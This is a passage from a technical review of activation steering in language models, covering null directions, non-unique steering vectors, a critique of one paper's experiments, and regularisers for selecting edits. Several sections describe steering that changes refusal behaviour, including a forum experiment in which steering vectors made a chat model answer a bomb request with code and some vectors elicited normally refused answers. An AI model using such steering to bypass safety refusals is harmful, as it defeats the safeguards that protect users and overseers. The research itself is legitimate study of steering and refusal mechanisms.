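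The argument that Nikolaou and colleagues use for the weights also works for h, because the Jacobian's determinant is an analytic function of h. The determinant is not zero everywhere, because when h is very long, normalisation makes the later blocks insensitive to small changes in it, so the Jacobian approaches the identity and its determinant approaches 1. The Jacobian therefore has full rank for almost every activation, and an exact full distribution leaves no free dimensions at layer 16. When the final length is lost to rounding, one free dimension remains and the solutions form a curve. There may be other solutions further away, because an invertible Jacobian rules out only nearby ones.

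This result assumes an edit at a single position. Cavanagh and colleagues treat all the token embeddings of a message as variables, which gives n × d unknowns for n tokens. The next-token distribution depends on only one final activation, so the null space has at least (n − 1) × d dimensions, even with the whole distribution fixed. The same bound holds for edits at layer 16, so editing all positions of an eight-token question leaves at least 28,672 dimensions free.

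### Null and near-null directions in real models

Whether a direction is null depends on which part of the model one examines. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits. Yet a few neurons in the last layer write strongly and almost exclusively into these directions. This still affects the output, because the added length makes the final LayerNorm divide all the other components by a larger number.

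Suppose the three-number model divides h by its length before applying W. Token A then gets a probability of 69% with h = (0.5, 1, 0) and 57% with h = (0.5, 1, 3). The third coordinate is null for W but not for the complete forward map, because it changes the model's confidence, though not the ranking of the tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing single neurons at their average value, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six neurons that write into the near-null space, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

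Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found something similar in Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of recurring directions. Only 0.4% of these directions lined up with the ten weakest directions of the unembedding matrix, but they made up 40% of the directions active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Removing some of them changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and the change was smaller when the normalisation scale was frozen. Adding null directions to a steering vector is therefore likely to change the model's confidence if those directions are taken from the unembedding matrix alone.

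For the complete map, one can measure how close a direction is to null by how much it changes the output distribution. Cavanagh and colleagues use a standard approximation for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If a small edit changes the logit of token v by aᵥ, then

divergence ≈ ½ × (variance of aᵥ, with each token weighted by its probability pᵥ)

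The weighting explains why a full distribution can determine the state exactly but constrain it only weakly. In the Sunday target, almost all of the 128,256 tokens have negligible probability. If a token has a probability of one in a million, raising its logit by 1 changes the divergence by less than one millionth. Such tokens supply most of the equations that determine g, but a steerer who stops when the divergence is small enough hardly enforces those equations.

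Real models seem to have many near-null directions. Cavanagh and colleagues cite an analysis of GPT-2 in which the output was sensitive to an effective number of dimensions of at most a few dozen out of 768. They also changed single tokens in 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and measured how well different distances predicted the change in Qwen3-0.6B's output. Ordinary distance between embeddings had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the change. A distance that added up the model's local sensitivity along the path from one message to the other reached 0.84. The size of an edit therefore predicts its effect poorly, but the Jacobian predicts it fairly well if it is recomputed along the path.

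*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a similar pattern at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The singular values of the averaged Jacobian fall quickly, so a few directions account for most of the effect on the final layer. The paper divides activation space into a "live" part and a "quiet" part, varying the cut-off between them.

However, an averaged Jacobian can exaggerate the number of near-null directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction's effect in the average depends on both how strong and how consistent its effects are across contexts. If a direction has strong effects that differ between contexts, they can largely cancel out in the average, even though the direction would still change the output on any particular prompt. The GPT-2 analysis is better evidence for steering a single prompt because it measures sensitivity at individual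 activations.

### One vector for many prompts, or for many tokens

So far the target has concerned one prompt. A steering vector v that has to work on N prompts must satisfy

Fᵢ(hᵢ + v) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, N

where each prompt has its own activation hᵢ and its own forward map Fᵢ. Stacking the N Jacobians on top of one another gives a taller matrix, and a direction is null for the whole set only if it is null for every prompt. With seven conditions per prompt, the rank is at most 7N, so at least 4,096 − 7N dimensions stay free. Seven starting days and counts from one to seven make 49 weekday questions. If some vector gives the chosen distribution on all 49, the solutions still have at least 3,753 dimensions. The guarantee runs out at 586 prompts.

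The actual rank depends on how similar the Jacobians are. If they were identical, 49 prompts would impose no more first-order conditions than one prompt. Ostrow and colleagues found that some directions have consistent effects across contexts in the models they tested, but that consistency drops after the leading directions. Additional prompts should therefore narrow the choice of v, but by fewer than seven dimensions each where their effects overlap.

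Adding prompts can also leave no solution. To reproduce the full distribution on two prompts, a vector must meet about twice as many conditions as it has numbers, and it generally cannot meet them all exactly. Castiglione and colleagues encounter the same problem with weights. For a single data point, they can produce any desired change in a layer's activations by changing its weights. For a large batch, the desired changes may be incompatible, so their method finds the closest achievable set.

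Fixing later tokens also adds equations. The edited activation influences later positions through attention, and Ostrow and colleagues define a separate Jacobian for each distance between the edited token and the token it affects. If the steerer specifies the text that follows and seven independent probabilities at each of ten further positions, that adds at most 70 equations, so at least 4,019 dimensions remain. A direction that barely affects the next word can have a much larger effect on later ones, which matters for judging whether a state's influence extends beyond the answer.

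These extra equations probably overlap. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges logits in a matrix that pairs about 10,000 text beginnings with about 10,000 continuations, and finds that the matrix has low-rank structure. A limited set of numbers about the beginning therefore largely predicts the logits in all the continuations. However, the beginnings are ordinary text, and a steered activation may not follow the same pattern.

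In practice, later tokens do seem to add information about the prompt. When Nazir and colleagues gave their prompt-recovery model 16 steps of output from Llama 2 Chat instead of one, exact recovery rose from 24.3% to 40.5%. They suggest that parts of the prompt may not become apparent until later in the reply. The first distribution may already contain that information, but too faintly for the recovery model to use, as we would expect from near-null directions.

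### Non-uniqueness of states, vectors and representations

The literature uses "non-unique" and "non-identifiable" for three different situations:

- **A state is non-unique** when several activations give the target output for one prompt. The weights and the prompt are fixed, and the solutions form the preimage of the target.
- **A steering vector is non-unique** when several vectors give the desired outputs on a whole set of prompts. Each vector must meet the conditions for all the prompts, so two activations that are interchangeable on one prompt may correspond to vectors that are not interchangeable on the set.
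- **A representation is non-unique** when one can change all of a model's activations, together with the weights that read and write them, and leave every output the same.

One way to change the representation in the three-number model is to swap the first two columns of W and also swap h₁ and h₂ in every activation. The logits stay the same for every input. The solution (0.5, 1, anything) becomes (1, 0.5, anything), which is the same solution in different coordinates.

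Carlini and colleagues prove that a full transformer allows any rotation of this kind. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so RMSNorm gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. We can therefore rotate everything that each block writes to the residual stream and build the reverse rotation into the weights that read from it. The family of rotations has d(d − 1)/2 dimensions, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. The family is slightly smaller for LayerNorm, because the rotation must also not interfere with the subtraction of the average. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) compares such a family to different source code for the same program.

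None of these 8.4 million dimensions gives a steerer another way to edit a given model. With the weights fixed, rotating one activation usually changes the output. In a rotated copy of the model, the correspondingly rotated steering vector v has exactly the same effect. The freedom matters when moving a vector from one model to another, because two separately trained models can represent the weekdays with the same geometry and still need different vectors. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* makes this point about a common similarity score, which can show that two representations match well but not how to align them.

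Two models can also give the same output on every prompt but respond differently to steering. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a small network with a residual width of 64 whose inputs used only 8 dimensions. The weights that act on the other 56 dimensions never affect the output, so 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix can change without changing the output. If two networks differed only in those numbers, an edit that pushed an activation into the unused dimensions would generally make their outputs differ. If they instead differed only by a rotation of their internal states, an edit rotated to match would always have the same effect.

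### Generating many inputs for one output

Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, turn the dimension count into a procedure for producing solutions. They trained networks with one, two and six layers to recognise handwritten digits, and then looked for images that give a chosen distribution over the ten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and the distribution fixes nine independent numbers, so at least 775 dimensions should be free where the rank is constant. The procedure works backwards from the output:

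1. Take the logarithms of the chosen probabilities and subtract their average, which gives one possible set of logits.
2. Undo the layer's activation function. They use SELU, which never gives the same output for two different inputs.
3. Undo the layer's matrix with a pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest vector that the matrix sends to the required value. Very small singular values are treated as zero to keep the numbers from growing out of control.
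4. Add a random vector from the matrix's null space, which leaves that layer's output unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer below, then run the finished image through the network to check the result.

Repeating the procedure with new random vectors gives new images. All the images that Pattichis and colleagues show score at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images for the one-layer network look somewhat like digits, while those for the deeper networks look like random noise. The six-layer network still classifies 96.9% of real validation images correctly.

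The paper describes the method as generating all possible images for a given distribution, which is too strong. The first step keeps only one of the many sets of logits that give the same probabilities, and treating small singular values as zero makes some inversions approximate. SELU also never outputs a value below about −1.76, so a random null-space vector can require a value that the layer below cannot produce. The procedure reports an error when an inversion fails, but the paper doesn't give the failure rate. The images still show that very different inputs can share an output, which rules out uniqueness.

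The layer-by-layer method needs simple layers that can be inverted one at a time, so it can't be applied directly to a transformer's attention blocks. For two vision transformers, Pattichis and colleagues instead start from a random image and use the Jacobian to correct it until its output matches the desired one. Each run finds one image, and different starting points can lead to different images. These images also look like noise and meet the same thresholds.

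## Experiments on interchangeable steering vectors

A dimension count shows that many activations can share an output, but not whether the steering vectors that people extract in practice are interchangeable. Venkatesh and Kurapath test this. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, gives the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. Their Proposition 1 states that steering vectors are not identifiable, because each has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions. In their experiments, changing a vector's direction barely changes how the replies score. This is consistent with the proposition but doesn't confirm it, because two vectors can earn similar scores without producing the same output.

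### The proposition and its linear approximation

The proof uses a linear approximation, under which adding any multiple of a null direction v₀ of the Jacobian to the steering vector v leaves the logits unchanged. This gives an infinite family of vectors v + βv₀, almost none of which are proportional to v.

The algebra is correct, but the Jacobian in the proof covers the logits of the whole vocabulary, so it almost always has full rank and the only possible v₀ is zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead use an effective rank, which counts only the singular values above some fraction of the largest, for example 1%. The directions this leaves out are only near-null, so they still have a small effect on the logits, and the proof allows β to be arbitrarily large, which can make that effect large.

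The proof also takes v₀ from the null space of one prompt's Jacobian, although v₀ would have to be null for every prompt.

The definition also requires equal outputs at every strength, which is a problem because the error of the linear approximation grows with α². When α is very large, αv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, so two vectors that point in different directions give different logits, provided that the unembedding matrix has full rank. Taken literally, the definition makes v equivalent only to rescaled copies of itself. The weaker claim that many vectors have nearly the same effect at the strengths people use could still be true, but only experiments can establish that.

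Venkatesh and Kurapath report effective ranks of 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B. They estimated the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, but a covariance matrix computed from 200 points has a rank of at most 199, however wide the model is. Covariance also shows where activations vary from prompt to prompt, whereas the Jacobian shows which changes in activations affect the output. The output may respond strongly to a direction along which natural activations hardly vary. The paper's figures for the null space's share of all dimensions, 94% and 86%, don't match the models' widths. A rank of 57 out of 4,096 would leave 98.6%, and 139 out of 2,048 would leave 93.2%.

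### Adding a perpendicular vector

For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath started with the difference-of-means vector v of their contrasting prompts. A formality pair asks for a professional message and a casual message on the same topic. They then drew a random vector, removed its component along v, and added the remainder to v. An earlier version of the paper compares v with this sum on 100 new prompts, with ten replies per prompt. Each reply receives a score from 0 to 1 based on marker words, sentence length and stylistic features.

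They summarise the comparison with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. The earlier version covers three traits and gives these results for ten random vectors:

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d | Correlation of scores | Random vector alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
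| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The current version extends the test to five traits, and d again stays mostly below 0.2.

The last column gives the result of steering with the random vector alone, without v. Venkatesh and Kurapath read the values near 100% as evidence that perpendicular vectors steer as well as v does. But it would be surprising if almost any random direction made a model more formal, more polite and funnier. More likely, the scores hardly respond to steering of any kind. The formality results also suggest this. Across strengths from 0 to 2, the two vectors' average scores differed by less than 0.023, which the paper describes as a deviation of under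 2.5%. Those figures imply scores of around 0.9, which would leave little room for steering to raise them.

The correlations don't support equivalence either. The paper predicted a small d and a high correlation, but the correlations range from 0.016 to 0.414. Random sampling of the replies could explain the low values, since two runs with the same vector would also differ. Correlating two such runs would have shown how high a correlation to expect if the vectors were equivalent.

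### Perpendicular directions and null directions

A vector perpendicular to v need not lie in the null space. In the three-number model, where the logits are 2h₁ and 0.1h₂, if v = (0, 1, 0), the perpendicular vector (1, 0, 0) moves the logits 20 times as far as v does. If v were (1, 0, 1) instead, the null direction (0, 0, 1) would not be perpendicular to it. The experiment therefore tests the proposition only if random perpendicular vectors are nearly null.

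If the added vector is short relative to v, the test would show little difference even when the direction isn't null. The earlier version chose the added vector's length so that the perturbed vector was about as long as v. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a perpendicular vector makes v longer, so the two lengths can be close only when the added vector is short. The current version adds a unit vector but doesn't give the length of v. This addition would turn v by 45 degrees if v had length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v had length 10.

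An appendix to the current version avoids this problem by adding perpendicular vectors with the same length as v and measuring how far the logits move. For truthfulness in Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved them by 118.24, while steering itself moved them by 113.06. A null direction would not have moved them at all. This distance treats all tokens alike, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities of the likely tokens changed, but the proposition is about logits, and those clearly changed.

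The appendix also compares this movement with a control in which a random vector replaces v. The ratio is below 1, at about 0.71 for Qwen, which is the value expected from geometry alone. Adding a perpendicular vector of length |v| moves the activation by |v|, whereas replacing v with such a vector moves it by √2 |v|, so the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. It is therefore not evidence that the perturbed vector stays closer to v than chance would allow.

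Even the scores sometimes differ. On in-distribution prompts, the effect size d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above the threshold for a negligible effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compare difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. The two kinds scored similarly, though the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a reason to expect low cosines. Even in an idealised case with one perfect steering vector, the direction of greatest variance need not be that vector, so PCA may have found something else. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so −0.54 may mean only that the vector came out reversed. But a reversed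 vector should weaken the trait, and if it scores as well as the original, the score is a poor measure of steering.

### Hundreds of orthogonal code vectors

An experiment posted on a forum in 2024 provides better evidence that very different vectors can have similar effects. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 numbers. It started with a vector that made the model answer with Python code when added at layer 8, even when the user asked how to build a bomb. An unsupervised search had found this vector by looking for vectors of length 7 that greatly changed the activations at layer 16.

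The researcher then used gradient descent to search for substitutes, adjusting a new vector at layer 8 until the layer-16 activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens, matched those the original vector produced. After every step, the researcher removed any part of the new vector that lay along the original or an earlier substitute, so that each substitute had to point in a new direction.

This produced 1,558 mutually orthogonal vectors before the remaining ones shrank towards zero. Only the first 800 or so reliably made the model write code, though the post calls them all code vectors. Most of those after about the 1,030th led to refusals or to answers the model would normally refuse to give, and nearly all of those after about the 1,300th led to refusals.

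Most of the replies that contained code defined a Python class named after the bomb, but the attributes and methods differed, and vector 893 gave what looked like JavaScript. Some of this variety would have appeared even with a single vector, because the replies were random samples. For a more exact comparison, the researcher took one prompt and one token and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions under the original vector and under each substitute. The divergence stayed close to zero up to about vector 700, so hundreds of orthogonal vectors gave nearly the same distribution for that token.

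The substitute vectors were less efficient, however. They needed a length of about 20, and when the researcher shortened them to 7, the model refused as usual.

A single mechanism for writing code could account for all 800 orthogonal vectors. Suppose one direction, with unit vector e, causes the model to write code, and each substitute vector has a small component along it. The squared cosines between e and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share e equally, each can have a cosine of up to 1/√800, or about 0.035. At length 20, each would then have a component of up to about 0.7 along e. The original vector, at length 7, would have the same component with a cosine of 0.1.

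This explanation predicts that an average of the substitutes should also work, because averaging preserves the part they have in common. But the average of the first 20 led to a refusal. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n, and the model wrote code again when the researcher multiplied the average by √n. The push along e can't be the whole explanation if the overall length also matters, so the effect is at least partly nonlinear.

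### Vectors from different extraction methods

The forum experiment searched deliberately for substitutes. Several later studies compare vectors that ordinary extraction methods produce.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven prompt formats. Some formats included the answer, some began with an instruction, and some gave five worked examples. For each test question, they measured how much steering raised the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to that of the answer that did not. Vectors from all seven formats had a positive effect on average and no format was clearly the best, but the cosine similarities between the formats' vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

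Sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosines, because repeated samples within one format gave vectors with cosines above 0.99 with 200 to 500 examples. The cosines are low partly because the activations come from different positions. In formats that include the answer, the activation comes from the answer token, while in the others it comes from one step earlier, when the model is about to choose an answer.

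About a third of the test samples moved in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared where vectors from different formats succeed and fail. They mostly succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with many correlations above 0.8, but the correlations across individual samples are much more mixed. The vector from the format with five examples was negatively correlated with many of the others at the sample level. Swapping one vector for another would therefore give a similar average effect but change different answers.

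Braun attributes both the unreliability of steering and the differences in direction between vectors to the behaviours themselves. When the activation differences of the training pairs point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. On this view, a behaviour with scattered differences has no single direction, and each prompt format gives a different linear approximation to it.

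Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared methods that were less alike. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C, and steered the models to mention the hint in their reasoning. They computed two of the vectors as differences of means, one from real replies and one from templates, and trained the other two by gradient descent. In Gemma-3 12B, on the MMLU question set, all four vectors raised the share of replies that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

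The optimised vectors were almost exactly orthogonal to the difference-of-means vectors, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. However, Nguyen and colleagues measured these cosines on GPQA, a different question set from the one where steering had a large effect. On GPQA, the difference-of-means vector from real replies raised the share of replies that mentioned the hint by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. Since vectors with almost no effect would look interchangeable anyway, the study doesn't show that four orthogonal vectors all steer strongly. The 6-point rise was also a net change, as 22% of replies began to mention the hint under steering and 16% stopped.

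### Similar scores and identical outputs

Different vectors can easily have similar average scores, because requiring a given average imposes only one equation on a vector's 4,096 components, however many prompts are averaged. Unless the score is insensitive to every small change in the vector, the solutions near any given solution form a 4,095-dimensional surface. Requiring the same output on every prompt imposes at least one equation per prompt, and usually many more.

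*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal. When used for steering, all of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The refusals differed in style, which the paper attributes to features specific to each category. Refusal rates alone would therefore not distinguish these directions, although a reader could tell the replies apart.

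*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test than orthogonality. It looks for directions where removing one from the activations barely changes how the others are represented. In Gemma 2 2B, it found several such directions that influence refusal more than random vectors do, though those found later had weaker effects. The scores of Venkatesh and Kurapath fail this comparison with random vectors. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, likewise found that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well, and that one is enough. For refusals in general contexts, even a five-dimensional set of directions did not capture everything that steering could change.

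The evidence supports the claim that many different vectors get similar average scores. It also supports the claim that vectors can produce near-identical outputs on a single prompt when they are optimised to do so, as in the forum experiment. It does not support the stronger claim that commonly extracted vectors produce the same output across prompts, and Braun's sample-by-sample results are evidence against that claim. A proper test would compare the next-token distributions under two vectors of equal length on many new prompts, with a random vector of the same length as a control.

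## Stability and the regularisers that select one solution

A regulariser can select one activation among the many that give a target output. It can also protect against instability, where a slight change in the target moves the solution a long way, but a regulariser that makes the solution unique doesn't always make it stable.

### Small errors in the target

The three-number model has logits 2h₁ and 0.1h₂, and the target (1, 0.1) requires h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1. If the second logit in the target rises from 0.1 to 0.2, h₂ has to move from 1 to 2. The same rise in the first logit would move h₁ only from 0.5 to 0.55. Yet doubling h₂ lowers the probability of token A only from 71% to 69%.

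The condition number limits how much a relative error can grow between the target and the solution. For a matrix, it is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, which here is 2 / 0.1 = 20. The worst case for W is the target (1, 0), whose shortest solution is (0.5, 0, 0). An error of 0.1 in the second logit is 10% of the target's length, but it moves h₂ by 1, which is 200% of the solution's length. For the original target, the same error moves the solution by about 89% of its length.

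Real models are much worse conditioned than the toy model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, computed how strongly small edits at several layers of GPT-2 Small change its next-token distribution. Their sensitivity matrix had a condition number of about 10 million. Its eigenvalues are squared sensitivities, so an edit in the strongest direction has roughly 3,000 times the effect of an equally large edit in the weakest, compared with 20 times in the toy model.

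The conditioning also depends on what the target specifies. If the steerer fixes only the two probabilities, the only equation is 2h₁ − 0.1h₂ = 0.9. The shortest solution is about (0.449, −0.022, 0), and lowering token A from 71% to 69% moves it by only 0.05. Dropping an equation that barely affected the output removes the instability but adds one more free dimension.

### Tikhonov regularisation and its relatives

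The standard remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, which replaces the equation Wh = z with a compromise:

minimise |Wh − z|² + λ|h|²

The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises a long activation, and the positive number λ sets the balance. There is exactly one minimum for any λ above zero. With the original target and λ = 0.1, it is

h₁ = (2 × 1) / (2² + 0.1) ≈ 0.488

h₂ = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1² + 0.1) ≈ 0.091

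h₃ = 0

The method multiplies the exact solution's component along each singular direction by σ² / (σ² + λ), where σ is that direction's singular value. The component along the strong direction keeps 98% of its value, and the one along the weak direction keeps 9%. If the second target logit rises to 0.2, h₂ rises from 0.091 to 0.182, a change of 0.091, compared with 1 for the exact solution.

In exchange, the second logit comes out as 0.009 instead of 0.1. That is a large error if the steerer needs both logits, but it barely changes the probabilities, since token A gets 72% instead of 71%.

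Two other methods are at opposite ends of this trade-off. The minimum-norm solution is the shortest activation that produces the target exactly, and it is the limit of the Tikhonov solution as λ approaches zero. It fixes the value of h₃, which nothing else constrains, but does not improve stability. Truncation, which Pattichis and colleagues used to invert their digit classifiers, treats every singular value below a cut-off as zero. With a cut-off between 0.1 and 2, it ignores the second logit entirely.

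| Method | Solution | Logits (target 1 and 0.1) | Change in h₂ when the second target logit rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1 and 0.1 | 1 |
| Tikhonov, λ = 0.01 | (0.499, 0.5, 0) | 0.998 and 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Tikhonov, λ = 0.1 | (0.488, 0.091, 0) | 0.976 and 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Truncation | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 |

Wang, Valavanis and colleagues describe choosing λ as balancing the bias that the regulariser introduces against the noise it suppresses, and list several methods. One is Morozov's discrepancy principle, which raises λ until the miss is as large as the known error in the data. Someone steering a model has no measurement error but can use a tolerance instead. If a total miss of 0.1 in the logits is acceptable, the principle gives a λ of about 0.15 here.

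### What gradient descent chooses by default

People who solve for a steering vector often add no regulariser, and gradient descent then makes the choice for them. To minimise ½|Wh − z|², each step changes h by a multiple of

Wᵀ(z − Wh)

The third row of Wᵀ contains only zeros, so gradient descent never changes h₃. Starting from (0, 0, 0), it converges to (0.5, 1, 0), and starting from (0, 0, 3), it converges to (0.5, 1, 3). For any linear map, gradient descent leaves the null-space component at its starting value and so converges to the solution closest to the starting point. This is the minimum-norm solution only if the starting point has no null-space component, as is the case at zero.

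The pseudoinverse has the same property when used to compute a change of state. Castiglione and colleagues point out that it does not change the state along directions that a layer discards. They also show that the choice of norm determines how a correction is spread over several layers, and they construct a norm under which no single layer dominates. Anyone who steers a model by editing many layers at once also has to choose a norm.

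Stopping early also acts as a regulariser. With a step size of 0.25, h₁ reaches 0.5 in a single step, while the remaining error in h₂ shrinks by 0.25% per step. After 38 steps h₂ is 0.091, the value that Tikhonov regularisation gave with λ = 0.1, and h₂ takes 277 steps to get halfway to 1. An optimiser that stops once the output looks right will therefore have moved mostly along the strong directions.

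These facts depend on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for training neural networks, divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of that coordinate's gradient. Suppose both methods solve 2a + b = 5 starting from a = b = 0. Plain gradient descent moves a twice as fast as b and reaches the nearest solution, (2, 1). Adam moves both at the same speed and reaches about (1.67, 1.67), which is further away. The two solutions differ along a null direction, so Adam has changed the null component.

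They also depend on the map being linear. In a transformer, the null directions change as the activation changes, so even plain gradient descent can move along directions that were null at the start and may not find the nearest solution. Different starting points can still lead to different solutions, as Subramani and colleagues found.

### A regulariser as a prior

Wang, Valavanis and colleagues explain that minimising a data term plus a regulariser, as in the Tikhonov problem, is the same as finding the most probable solution under Bayes' rule. The data term is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and the regulariser is the negative logarithm of the prior, which is the probability of each state before one looks at the target.

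A squared-length penalty corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction. If the steerer tolerates an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each logit, then λ = 0.1 gives the prior a standard deviation of √(0.1² / 0.1), or about 0.32, for each number in the activation. The exact solution h₂ = 1 is more than three standard deviations from zero, which is why the method does not select it.

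The Bayesian calculation also gives the uncertainty that remains once the target is known. The standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.05 for h₁ and to 0.30 for h₂, and stays at 0.32 for h₃. The regularised problem has a unique answer, but we learn almost nothing about h₂ and nothing about h₃ from the target, so their reported values come from the prior.

A prior used in steering has no true state to match, unlike one used in medical imaging. It can encode a preference, such as disturbing the model as little as possible, or a prediction about which states the model tends to occupy. The preference and the prediction may favour different states, and existing regularisers combine them in different proportions.

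### Small edits and sparse edits

Most people who regularise their steering edits penalise the edit's length, which centres the prior on the current activation rather than on zero. This assumes that equal steps are equally acceptable in every direction. Image classifiers give a reason to doubt this. Weber (2021), in *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs*, notes that gradient descent from a random image often stops at a nearby "inverse" that looks almost the same as the starting image but receives the desired label. To avoid such adversarial examples, people who invert image networks add further penalties, such as total variation, which favours smooth images.

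A very short steering vector could similarly work by accident, using a direction that later layers happen to be sensitive to without resembling anything the model does when it computes "Sunday". People can see that a noisy picture is odd, but they can't tell that an activation is odd by looking at its 4,096 numbers.

Another option is sparsity, which means changing a few numbers rather than changing them all a little. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) rescale and shift individual activation values across many layers to make a model's activations on toxic sentences resemble those on non-toxic ones. Their penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, and a second term pushes the changes in whole layers to zero. They needed only 32 sentences of each kind.

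Without the penalty, the method cut Qwen-7B's share of toxic replies on the harder of two test sets from 25.2% to 15.4%, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 74.3% to 73.6%. With the penalty, the method edited about 1% of the activation values, kept the reduction in toxicity, and improved both MMLU accuracy and the model's predictions of ordinary text. In this case, most of the edit made without the penalty was unnecessary and some of it was harmful.

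Sparse edits might also be easier to combine. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate edits for concepts such as "night" and "elephant" in Gemma 2 2B and applied two at a time. Both concepts appeared in 16% of the texts without sparsity and 19% with it, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method that fitted each layer separately. Most of the gain over that method therefore came from training the layers together.

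A sparsity penalty also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinate system for the model's internal states generally turns an edit to one coordinate into an edit to many, though the edit's Euclidean length stays the same. Preferring sparse edits therefore makes sense only if the individual coordinates play distinct roles in the model's computation.

### Penalising changes in the output

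A regulariser can measure the effects of an edit instead of the edit itself. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a separate vector at each token just before the unembedding matrix, and adjust these vectors to raise a reward model's score. They compare several ways of limiting the edit. Their own penalty is the approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier, which is based on the variance of the logit changes.

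They tested the penalties on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a small open-weight model. The divergence in this table is a total over the whole reply, and the reward is for the best reply found:

| Penalty | Reward | Length of the vectors | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Variance of logit changes | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |

The squared-length penalty did worse than drawing 256 replies from the unsteered model and keeping the best, which scored 8.89. This is weak evidence against measuring length, because the penalty may have been too strong. Its vectors were so short that they hardly changed the output, and a fair comparison would match the methods on divergence. Comparing the variance penalty with no penalty is more informative. The variance penalty's vectors are 72% as long as the unpenalised ones. If divergence grew with the square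 of length, it would have fallen to about 83, but it fell to 47.5, so the penalty seems to have changed the vectors' directions as well as their lengths. The 0.29 gain in reward could be chance, because rewards varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt.

A penalty on outputs can't select among activations in the same preimage, because they all produce the same output and so have the same penalty. It can select among different outputs when the target doesn't fully specify the output.

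### Dual steering

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into an exact theory for the last layer. It addresses how to change one concept, such as male to female, while disturbing the rest of the next-token distribution as little as possible.

Let h be the final activation and w(y) the row of the unembedding matrix for token y. The logarithm of the softmax denominator is

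A(h) = log Σ exp(w(y) · h)

and the divergence between the distributions at two activations is

KL(P_h ‖ P_h′) = A(h′) − A(h) − ∇A(h) · (h′ − h)

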